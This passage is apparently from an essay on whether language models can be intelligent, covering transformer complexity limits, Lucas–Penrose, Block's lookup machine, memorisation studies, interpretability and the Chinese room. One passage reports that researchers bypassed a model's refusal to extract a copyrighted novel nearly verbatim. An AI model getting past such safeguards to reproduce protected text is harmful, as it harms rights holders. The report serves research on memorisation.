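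Even if the conjecture is true, its practical effect is small. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), the number of layers has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rearrangements. If each round of pairing took four layers, a network with 96 layers could handle 24 rounds, enough for almost 17 million swaps. So the theorem does not explain why a large model loses track after fifty swaps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* warns against inferring that it does, and reports that trained models learn shortcuts that work for lists as long as those in training but fail on longer ones.

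### One swap at a time

The problem becomes easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so each step takes a small, fixed amount of work. The list of swaps can then be as long as the model has room for. AI researchers call this intermediate writing a chain of thought. It works here because each token the model writes gives it another pass through the same layers.

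Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate steps, for an input of length n:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and some others |
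| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. The cup game is a finite automaton with 120 states. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible to compute.

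The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far and looks back for the last symbol written there. Merrill and Sabharwal contributed a way to encode tape positions so that two codes match perfectly only when the positions are the same, even if the transformer computed them at different points in the text.

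The construction assumes a slightly idealised transformer. Each attention head spreads its weight equally over some tokens and gives the rest none. A token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself, and the network can apply a standard rescaling step to selected parts of its internal numbers. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

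Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They fixed the precision of the network's numbers and allowed a different network for each input length, with a width that grows as the logarithm of that length. With T intermediate steps, such a network can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In their experiments, intermediate steps greatly improved the accuracy of small transformers with few layers on tasks that included combining rearrangements of five items.

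A language model run in a loop with unlimited storage can, in principle, compute anything computable. Dale Schuurmans showed this in 2023 by connecting an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM, to an external read-write memory. Given suitable prompts, and with no change to its parameters, the model carried out the rules of a Turing machine that is universal in the same sense as Babbage's Analytical Engine. In 2024 Schuurmans and two colleagues replaced the separate memory with the model's own output, which could grow without limit and was fed back in a piece at a time. They checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules this required. Both results assume unlimited storage, which no real system has, and a model that never makes a mistake in applying the rules.

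These theorems count against P3, which holds that repetition changes quantity but not kind. The only difference between the rows of the table is how often the same network runs. If the usual conjectures are right, repetition alone expands the class of problems the network can solve from one that excludes the cup game to one that includes everything solvable in polynomial time. A defender can reply, as with test scores, that P3 was about thought, but must then give up any claim that repetition cannot produce new abilities.

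### The Lucas–Penrose argument

A person tracking cups with pencil and paper also works one step at a time, so none of this separates people from machines. Separating them would require an ability that people have and no algorithm can have. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematical insight is such an ability, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

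Both rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof exact enough that a machine could check every proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that any consistent system that can prove a moderate amount of number theory leaves at least one truth unproved. For a system S, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about numbers, G, that amounts to "S contains no proof of G". If S contained a proof of G, that proof could be verified within S, so S would also prove that G is false and be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

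The argument then goes as follows:

L1. If some algorithm produces everything a mathematician can come to know about numbers, then some formal system S proves exactly those things.

L2. The mathematician can know that S is consistent.

L3. If S is consistent, G is true and S does not prove it.

L4. So the mathematician can know that G is true, although S does not prove it.

L4 contradicts L1, so no algorithm produces everything a mathematician can come to know. Penrose, quoted in Wright's *Intuitionists Are Not Turing Machines* (1995), says that there will always be propositions that the mathematician's "algorithm cannot provide an answer for".

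L3 is Gödel's theorem, and nobody disputes it. L2 is the doubtful premise. Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional too. The mathematician can go further and conclude that G is true only by knowing that S is consistent. Such knowledge is plausible for the usual axioms of arithmetic, which are short and familiar. But the S in L1 would have to capture everything a mathematician's brain can do in arithmetic. It might be billions of lines long, and nobody has explained how a person could tell that it was consistent. Able logicians have been wrong about the consistency of much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege published axioms that he took to be truths of logic, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

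Mathematicians also contradict themselves. Lucas replied that people who notice a contradiction withdraw a statement, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to prove every statement. But a programmer can write a program that withdraws statements too.

Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas could establish at most that, if he is a machine, he can't know which one. This conclusion is odd, but it is compatible with people being machines, since nobody has a full description of their own program. Gödel's own conclusion was also weaker than Lucas's. He held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical questions it can never settle, and his theorem doesn't show which.

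C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacks. Similarly, if a particular machine cannot prove a sentence, that doesn't show that the machine is less intelligent than someone who can. Turing wrote in 1950 that a person who asks a machine such a question and finds that it can't answer has beaten only that machine, and that another machine might be able to answer it.

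If someone adds G to S as a new axiom, the larger system has its own Gödel sentence, which Lucas can also point out, and so on. But a program can also add these sentences one after another. David Lewis objected that Lucas would outdo every machine only if he could continue through the whole series, which extends beyond every finite stage, and that Lucas had given no reason to think he could. A real mathematician states only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a short for loop could print them all from a list. The argument therefore has to be about an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and no lapses of attention, whose abilities are poor evidence about real human brains.

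In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid claiming that anyone could inspect S and find it consistent. Suppose I am S, and I know that my mathematical beliefs are sound, meaning all true. Then S together with the statement "I am S" must also be sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, even though the system cannot prove it. Yet if I am S, the enlarged system should be able to prove whatever I can see on the assumption that I am S. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the faulty assumption is that I know I am sound. That assumption by itself leads to a contradiction for any reasoner, machine or not, who can follow Gödel's proof. IAI's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* calls Penrose's argument the most persuasive of its type but finds it unsuccessful.

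These replies show that the argument fails as a proof, mainly because nobody has given a good reason to accept L2 for the system the argument needs. It remains possible, but unproved, that human insight is algorithmic.

### What AI-found proofs show about the argument

Lucas and Penrose claimed that for each machine there is some truth that people can know and the machine cannot prove. A long list of machine-made proofs does not refute this claim. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, for example, came with versions verified by the proof-checking program Lean. But Lean's rules make up a formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from finding very hard proofs inside one.

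An AI's failures do not support Penrose's argument either. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. But people had not solved the rest, so those failures do not show human insight going beyond an algorithm.

The proofs do undermine a more modest and more natural belief, that finding a proof which has escaped mathematicians for decades takes insight that no mechanical process could replace. Aaronson writes that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end in a diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book". Ack(x) uses the same method, since it takes the xth function in a series at the value x and so outgrows every function in the series. Gödel's construction of G uses it too. A machine has therefore made original use of the kind of reasoning that Lucas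 thought would always put people ahead of machines.

Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a language model is not consistent. Its output includes guesses, mistakes and sometimes contradictions, and the checking program rejects the faulty proofs. The model is still an algorithm, but the statements it might produce do not form a consistent set of theorems, so L3 doesn't apply to it. Turing told an audience in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent, and that theorems like Gödel's leave open how much intelligence a fallible machine might show.

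### Computing a function and being intelligent

The most important practical limit on loops is time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A loop that tries every group of 300 would find them if they exist, but there are far too many groups to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. If P ≠ NP, as Fortnow believes, no efficient algorithm for the general problem exists. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve it efficiently either, so this limit doesn't give them an advantage over machines.

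Fortnow's explanation of why P ≠ NP is so hard to prove also applies to the for-loop objection. To show that no efficient algorithm can find groups of friends, one would have to rule out every candidate, including every possible set of weights for a neural network. Defending P3 likewise requires ruling out every arrangement of steps, and for something much vaguer than finding groups of friends. P1 doesn't help, because "it is a loop" is true both of programs that succeed at a task and of programs that fail.

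None of this shows that any loop is intelligent. The universal Turing machine that Schuurmans used has 15 states and two symbols, and its table of rules would fit on an index card. With enough tape and the right program written on it, the machine can compute anything the largest data centre can, but nobody would call its table of rules intelligent. Computing a function only means giving the right output for each input, and very different processes can do that. For example, one child might work out six times seven by adding up seven sixes, while another recites the answer from memory. Both give the right output, but only the first has shown any ability to work it out.

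## Stored answers and worked-out answers

Block's 1981 argument centres on the difference between working out six times seven and reciting the answer. He imagined a machine that can recite a good reply to anything anyone says, and argued that it would have no intelligence at all. If he is right, good answers alone never prove that a system is intelligent. That seems to support dismissing language models because of how they work.

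### A machine that stores every conversation

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds. He also considers what a system could do rather than what it tends to do, because someone who is paralysed or playing dumb doesn't type sensible replies but still has the underlying capacity. He arrives at a behaviourist definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

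He then describes a machine that fits the definition. A person can type only so much in an hour, on a keyboard with a finite number of keys, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the conversations that are left and runs this program:

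```
history = empty
while the hour is not over:
    history = history + what the judge types
    find the stored conversations that begin with history
    pick one of them at random
    reply = the next sentence in it
    history = history + reply
    show reply to the judge
```

In another version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible response, and so on, so the conversations branch like a tree. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* gives examples, with the aunt renamed Bubbles. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply is "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge types a row of x's and y's, the aunt replies that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

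The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it meets the definition of conversational intelligence, but it only finds its place in a list. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and in the later chapter, that of a jukebox. He concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that psychologism is right, because the process behind the behaviour matters too.

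A two-way radio also gives sensible replies if there is a clever person at the other end. Like Jones, who copied his chess moves from two grandmasters, it passes on intelligence that isn't its own. But the radio itself has no capacity to reply, because the person at the other end has to hear each question before answering. The programmers of the conversation machine never hear the questions, and the machine would still reply if they had all died before the test. Unlike the radio, the machine has the capacity to reply, so it refutes the definition.

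Block considers the machine unintelligent because so little happens between the question and the answer, not because its replies are copies. He argues in a footnote that an identical machine created by a cosmic accident would have no programmers to copy, but would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. His objection is therefore not quite the same as the complaint that language models echo the people who wrote their training text.

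### Block's replies to objections

Some of the objections Block considers are easy to answer. One is that a machine whose programmers finished last year can't discuss this morning's news. Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, after twenty-five years on his island, but he could still be intelligent.

A more serious objection is that people ordinarily judge intelligence by behaviour, so adding a condition about what happens inside gives the word a new meaning. Block answers with the case of Jones. People who find out where his moves came from stop calling him a genius without changing the meaning of any word, because it was always part of the concept that a performance can mislead.

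Block doesn't demand that a machine process information as people do, which would perhaps be chauvinist. His example of intelligent Martians allows for intelligence that works differently from ours. He claims only that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and he admits that he can't say much more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, even though they have no better definition. That is a fair way to refute behaviourism, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use Block's argument against language models, because they would need to know what richness is before they could say that a model lacks it.

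Block isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work like the machine. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in people, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist, and still be an atheist. In another footnote Block leans towards saying that searching a list falls below the minimum the word requires, which would presumably mean that nobody had ever been intelligent. He doesn't take seriously the possibility that people work this way, though. His readers will think of objections to his paper, and he finds it absurd to suppose that someone long ago recorded both his arguments and their objections and put the recordings in their heads.

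Another critic points out that the machine runs out of things to say after an hour. Block replies that people run out too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The critic can answer that people *would* go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and patience and never died, whereas the machine wouldn't. Block accepts this, but describing such an idealised person requires distinguishing memory and motivation from the mechanisms that handle language. The critic has then given up behaviourism by making claims about a person's internal workings.

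### How large the machine would be

Most people's first objection is that the machine is impossibly large. Block himself makes a rough estimate, supposing that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

It is enough to consider a single message of 1,000 characters, or about 200 words, written with 26 letters and a space:

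```
27^1000 ≈ 10^1431    possible messages
 2^1000 ≈ 10^301     plausible messages in English
```

The second line relies on Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. Most strings of letters are gibberish, so each additional character on average only doubles the number of plausible texts, instead of multiplying it by 27. Even so, a table with one reply to each plausible message would need 10^301 entries for the first turn alone.

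Stricter rules for the judge still leave a huge number of possible inputs. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) limits the judge to 500 characters and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, and still counts about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. Over fifty turns, that makes about 10^18,350 possible sequences of inputs. McDermott gives the total as 10^17,500, apparently because of an arithmetical slip, but no conclusion depends on the difference.

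In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) calculates how long a conversation a machine could sustain using only memorised replies. He supposes that each region of space about 10^-35 metres across could store one bit. At smaller scales, according to quantum theory, the energy needed to store anything would create a black hole. By a generous estimate, the whole universe could then hold 10^200 bits. Because the table of replies doubles in size with each extra bit of conversation, that storage would cover only about 670 bits of English, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

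Shieber (2014) argues in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* that a memorizing machine filling the universe could pass a Turing test of at most 37 seconds, or 27 seconds if signals have to cross the machine at the speed of light. A universe ten times as old, and so far larger, would add 0.6 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) calls a test of a few seconds "no Turing Test at all."

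Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because behaviourists made a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary counterexample can refute that kind of claim. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head and electron-sized creatures could do the recording.

Block's machine is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity to behave, but it doesn't show that any real system works that way. A language model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If a stored reply takes 1,000 bits, the model has room for 16 billion replies, or about 2^34. At about one bit of information per character, that is enough to cover every plausible message of up to roughly 34 characters, such as "What is the capital of Mongolia?", which has 32. People give these models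 whole contracts and programs to read, so a model that responds sensibly to them can't be looking up each message in a table.

If a model stores answers to common questions and reuses them for similar ones, as a defender of the for-loop objection might say, something still has to work out which questions are similar and how to adapt the answers. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. Keeping the name in a storage location reduces these to one branch, but the program is then no longer a pure table. Block suggested that a small set of trees and a "bag of tricks" might be enough to match ordinary human performance. McDermott answers that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Anyone who could shrink 10^18,350 branches to a practical size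 would have solved many of the problems that AI researchers work on.

### Whether size is the difference that matters

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a trade, in which enough memory reduces the computing to a minimum. The memory needed grows exponentially, so each extra unit of input length multiplies the size of the table. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers has about 10^40 entries. A schoolchild gets the same answers from 100 memorised sums of single digits, a rule for carrying, and twenty rounds of a for loop. The child's method can be so short because, unlike the table, it uses the structure of addition.

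Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies the same distinction to conversation. He supposes that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one becomes convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges would be absurdly large but finite, so a computer could in principle use it to converse. Anyone who claims that computers can't pass as human must therefore argue that it takes too many resources, not that it is uncomputable, as Penrose tried to. They might argue, for example, that any program able to do it would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this and sees little hope of anyone proving it soon.

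The distinction also suggests what is wrong with Block's machine. Aaronson discusses it alongside John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand. Critics replied that Searle tempts readers to imagine something like a giant table. If readers imagined a compact, efficient program instead, they would have to explain how it could be so small, and the natural explanation is that it represents concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, Block's machine may differ from a thinker simply because its size is exponential rather than feasible. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. It would mean that a system could behave exactly like one with a mind and yet lack a mind because it was too big.

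Block had already considered a proposal of this kind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly *without* an exponential explosion. Block points out that this is a condition on how a system works internally, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He then asks whether an intelligent system has to avoid the explosion or only put it off for long enough. People may only put it off, so they might not count as intelligent under the stricter rule, while some cut-down version of his machine might count under the looser one. He also objects that the condition is ad hoc.

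Shieber disagrees with the last point, arguing that a ban on exponential storage is just a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorised its replies. He also argues that a judge can check this condition from outside. No machine that fits in the universe could memorise enough replies to converse for more than a minute, so one that converses for an hour must be producing them some other way. If that is right, the inside can matter, as Block claims, and a judge can still learn a good deal about it from behaviour. Shieber concludes only that Block's machine does not refute the claim that passing the test is enough for intelligence, not that the claim is true.

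It seems better to treat small size as evidence than as a definition of intelligence, because a thermostat is small too. A language model's size, combined with how much it can do, shows that the model isn't a list of stored replies.

At the end of his paper, Block suggests that other processes might also not count as thought. One of his examples is a robot whose computer holds a theory of someone's psychology and uses it to deduce what that person would do. The computer doesn't need exponential storage, but Block says it is "hardly obvious" that deducing someone's thoughts is the same as having them. This example would be much more useful to opponents of AI, because it concerns a system that computes. But Block only sketched an argument for it, and Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim went too far.

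### Critics of the toaster verdict

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) thinks philosophers shouldn't spend time on Block's machine. He compares it to a cow that gives birth to an atom-for-atom copy of a shark. A biologist would think that anyone who asked whether the offspring was really a shark was joking. He also imagines something that attracts iron but lacks the internal alignment found in magnets. If physicists found one, they would have more important worries than what to call it. They are interested in the fact that the structure and the behaviour do go together. In the same way, Dennett holds that in our world nothing will ever pass the Turing test without being an intelligent, thinking agent.

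He also denies that looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness, because it doesn't matter much when the thinking takes place, as long as the answer comes in time. A navigator who takes a book of precomputed tables to sea is showing foresight. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night composing and memorising replies to things people might say, the jokes would still have been his.

The example of Wilde is persuasive because he composed the jokes he delivered, whereas Aunt Bertha's machine only delivers replies. Dennett accepts that someone who inspected such a machine might be unsure *whose* intelligence was at work, so he and Block disagree less than it first seems. They agree that someone must have thought of the replies (leaving aside cosmic accidents), and Block concluded only that the machine didn't.

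McDermott removes the programmers from Block's example. He supposes that scientists one day write an intelligent program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Another program could then run it automatically on everything a judge might type in an hour and record its replies. This would produce Block's tree without anyone having to think of the replies. Any computer that runs for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, and McDermott regards the tree as an optimised form of the same program, just as intelligent but with a shorter lifespan. He concludes that one can't dismiss the tree without considering it.

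However, an optimisation can preserve the answers and remove the thinking. If a programmer replaces a long calculation with its stored result, the output is the same, but the program no longer does the calculation when someone asks the question. The model of Aunt Bertha thought about each remark while the other program was filling in the table. It isn't clear why any thinking should happen again when the machine reads out the entry. Still, McDermott shows that Block's verdict needs an argument about *when* the processing has to occur, and Block doesn't give one.

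The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine is unintelligent but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour, so the example ends up supporting a version of behaviourism. At least one such fault is obvious, since someone who restarted the tree version and typed the same remarks would get exactly the same replies, and anyone who kept talking past the hour would get none. Block can always imagine a longer tape, but it would still be finite. Whether this rescues behaviourism depends on how much possible behaviour counts, and Block has already explained why a behaviourist can't count as much as an idealised person could produce.

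### What this does to the for-loop objection

Since the objection requires behaviourism to be false, its supporters can cite Block for the principle that one should look inside.

But Block objects to only one kind of internal process, in which the machine finds a stored reply and does almost nothing else. In the tree version, the machine needs less arithmetic to answer a question about general relativity than a pocket calculator needs for a sum. A language model runs every token through many layers of calculation. The for-loop objection is that such a system repeats too many simple steps, whereas the trouble with Block's machine is that it takes so few. Block also doesn't think that only people can have the right kind of internal process. The mechanisms for learning and problem solving that he would accept in a machine could be algorithms.

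So P1 isn't enough to show that Block's verdict applies to a language model. One would have to show that the model stores its answers, which researchers can investigate. The size calculation rules out a complete table, but many of a model's successes might still come from memorization.

### What trained networks store

Language models memorise text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. By this measure, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and passages that occurred many times in the data were easier to extract.

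Commercial models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed Ahmed, Feder Cooper and colleagues gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for the continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers bypassed its safeguards, then produced about 96%. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. The novel is an easy case because people have copied and quoted it so often, and all four models date from 2025. Tests like these also detect only text that the researchers already have, so they can miss other memorised material. They provide little evidence about how a model answers a question that nobody has asked before.

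John Morris and colleagues tried to measure how much a language model can store in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on ordinary text, they memorised it until they were nearly full. As the amount of data grew beyond that, they memorised less of each example and relied more on general patterns. The largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the same rate to much larger ones is a guess. If the rate does apply, a trillion-parameter model can store about 3.6 trillion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 trillion characters. Even at one bit per character, that is far more than a trillion-parameter model could store, so it would have to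 leave out most of the text or find something shorter to use in its place.

### What trained networks work out

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe a network that first stored answers and later worked them out. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but failed on the rest, as one would expect if it had stored the answers. Thousands of training steps later, its performance on the unseen pairs rose sharply until it was almost perfect. Stored answers can't explain that rise, because the training data didn't include the answers to the unseen pairs.

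The researchers worked out the method from the network's parameters and internal signals. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using sines and cosines, and combines them with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores each possible answer c to the sum of a and b roughly like this:

```
score(c) = sum, over five values of k,
           of cos(2π · k · (a + b − c) / 113)
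```

When c is the correct remainder, every cosine equals 1 and the score is at its maximum. For any other c, the cosines are less than 1 and tend to cancel out. To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the signal. The network failed when they removed the five frequencies it was thought to use, and did well when they removed the others.

They also found that the jump in performance was less sudden than it looked. The circular method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, which then faded away. A penalty on large parameters encouraged this, since the general method works with smaller parameters than storing thousands of separate answers does. The code was the same before and after, so someone who knew only that the network was a loop of simple steps couldn't have said whether it was recalling answers or working them out.

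This was a tiny network with a single task, and the researchers had chosen conditions in which the change would occur. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that some networks trained for the same task use a different method. Finding out what a large language model does is much harder, because it has so many parts and each may be involved in many unrelated tasks.

Anthropic researchers made some progress on this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units of activity that are easier to interpret than individual neurons, and traced which features influenced the next word. They then tested their explanations by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

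When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found that it used two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the total, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers describe some of the features on the last-digit path as lookup tables, so part of the answer is stored. The model uses these stored results much as a child uses memorized single-digit sums to work out sums the child has never seen. The same features were active in different kinds of text, such as a citation in which the model had to predict the year from a journal's volume number.

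When asked how it had found the answer, the model produced an explanation that involved carrying the one. It had presumably learned this explanation from people, and the explanation doesn't match what the researchers saw inside the model. McDermott's warning that grandmasters can't report how they choose their moves evidently applies to language models too.

The study's best evidence against mere recitation comes from poetry. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written the first word of the new line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. These other lines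 are hard to explain if the model was reciting a stored couplet. The result also counts against the inference that a model that produces one token at a time can't prepare for anything beyond the next token.

These examples are selected successes, as the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy doesn't always match the original, and the method doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the attention heads use. The model's other answers may depend more on memory, or on processes that nobody has yet described.

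A model can also work out its answers by a method that fails on some lists. Models that use shortcuts to track swaps among five cups do this. They can't have memorised the lists, because five cups allow ten different swaps, which makes 10^50 possible lists of fifty swaps.

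## Understanding, and the claim that only living things have it

A model that works out its answers might still not understand them. The strongest defence of P2 is that following rules is never understanding, however good the rules are. John Searle argued this in 1980 by describing a man in a room full of Chinese writing.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to Roger Schank's work at Yale on programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that a suitable program literally understands such stories, a view Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs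 as useful tools for studying the mind.

John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to work out, from the shapes alone, which characters to pass back. The people outside take these as answers to their questions, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He carries out the whole program without learning what any of the characters mean. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and that his German is worse than his French, but he puts the computer's understanding at zero.

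Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the reasoning as premises, which come to this:

R1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols without regard to meaning.

R2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.

R3. Form by itself is not content, and is not enough to produce it.

Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is supposed to establish R3. This conclusion is narrower than people often assume. Searle thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he leaves open whether a silicon machine could think too. He denies only that anything thinks simply because it runs the right program. That isn't enough to support the for-loop objection, which is that no AI system is intelligent, because a computer's hardware might conceivably produce thought in some other way. Searle finds that idea scientifically hopeless,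 but says that the room isn't meant to refute it.

### The whole room, the robot and the simulated brain

The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, his notes and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

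This answer works only if people understand whatever the processes inside them understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives reasons to doubt that. Jack Copeland suggests that parts of a cricketer's brain solve the equations needed to catch a ball, though most cricketers couldn't solve them. David Cole imagines someone outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe the man in the room. If the program also answered questions in Korean, those answers might express different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man, and his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence against it.

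Searle complains that his critics merely insist that the system understands, and he is right that Copeland and Cole don't show that it does. But he was relying on the man's ignorance to support R3, and that ignorance can't support it if something other than the man might understand. He also objects that a stomach can be described as processing information, so it would understand too. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that every program understands, but strong AI is the claim that the right program does, and a stomach can't answer questions as that program can.

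*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) interprets the Chinese room argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand when the part that manipulates its symbols doesn't. It is reasonable to ask this of AI researchers. Neuroscientists face a similar challenge, since no single neuron understands anything.

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its word for hamburgers has some connection with hamburgers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the motive with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will go from one unknown word to another, and must at some point connect a word to something that isn't a word. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and that he would move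 the robot's arms without knowing it. He adds that anyone who gives this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that it isn't enough, but replied that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world. Another kind might be right, though Fodor didn't know which.

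A program might instead simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If it did, it would seem odd to say that the speaker understands Chinese and the program doesn't. Searle replaces the program with water pipes laid out like the brain's connections, and has the man open and close the valves. He takes it as obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to cause thought, and he later compared it to a simulated stomach, which doesn't digest pizza.

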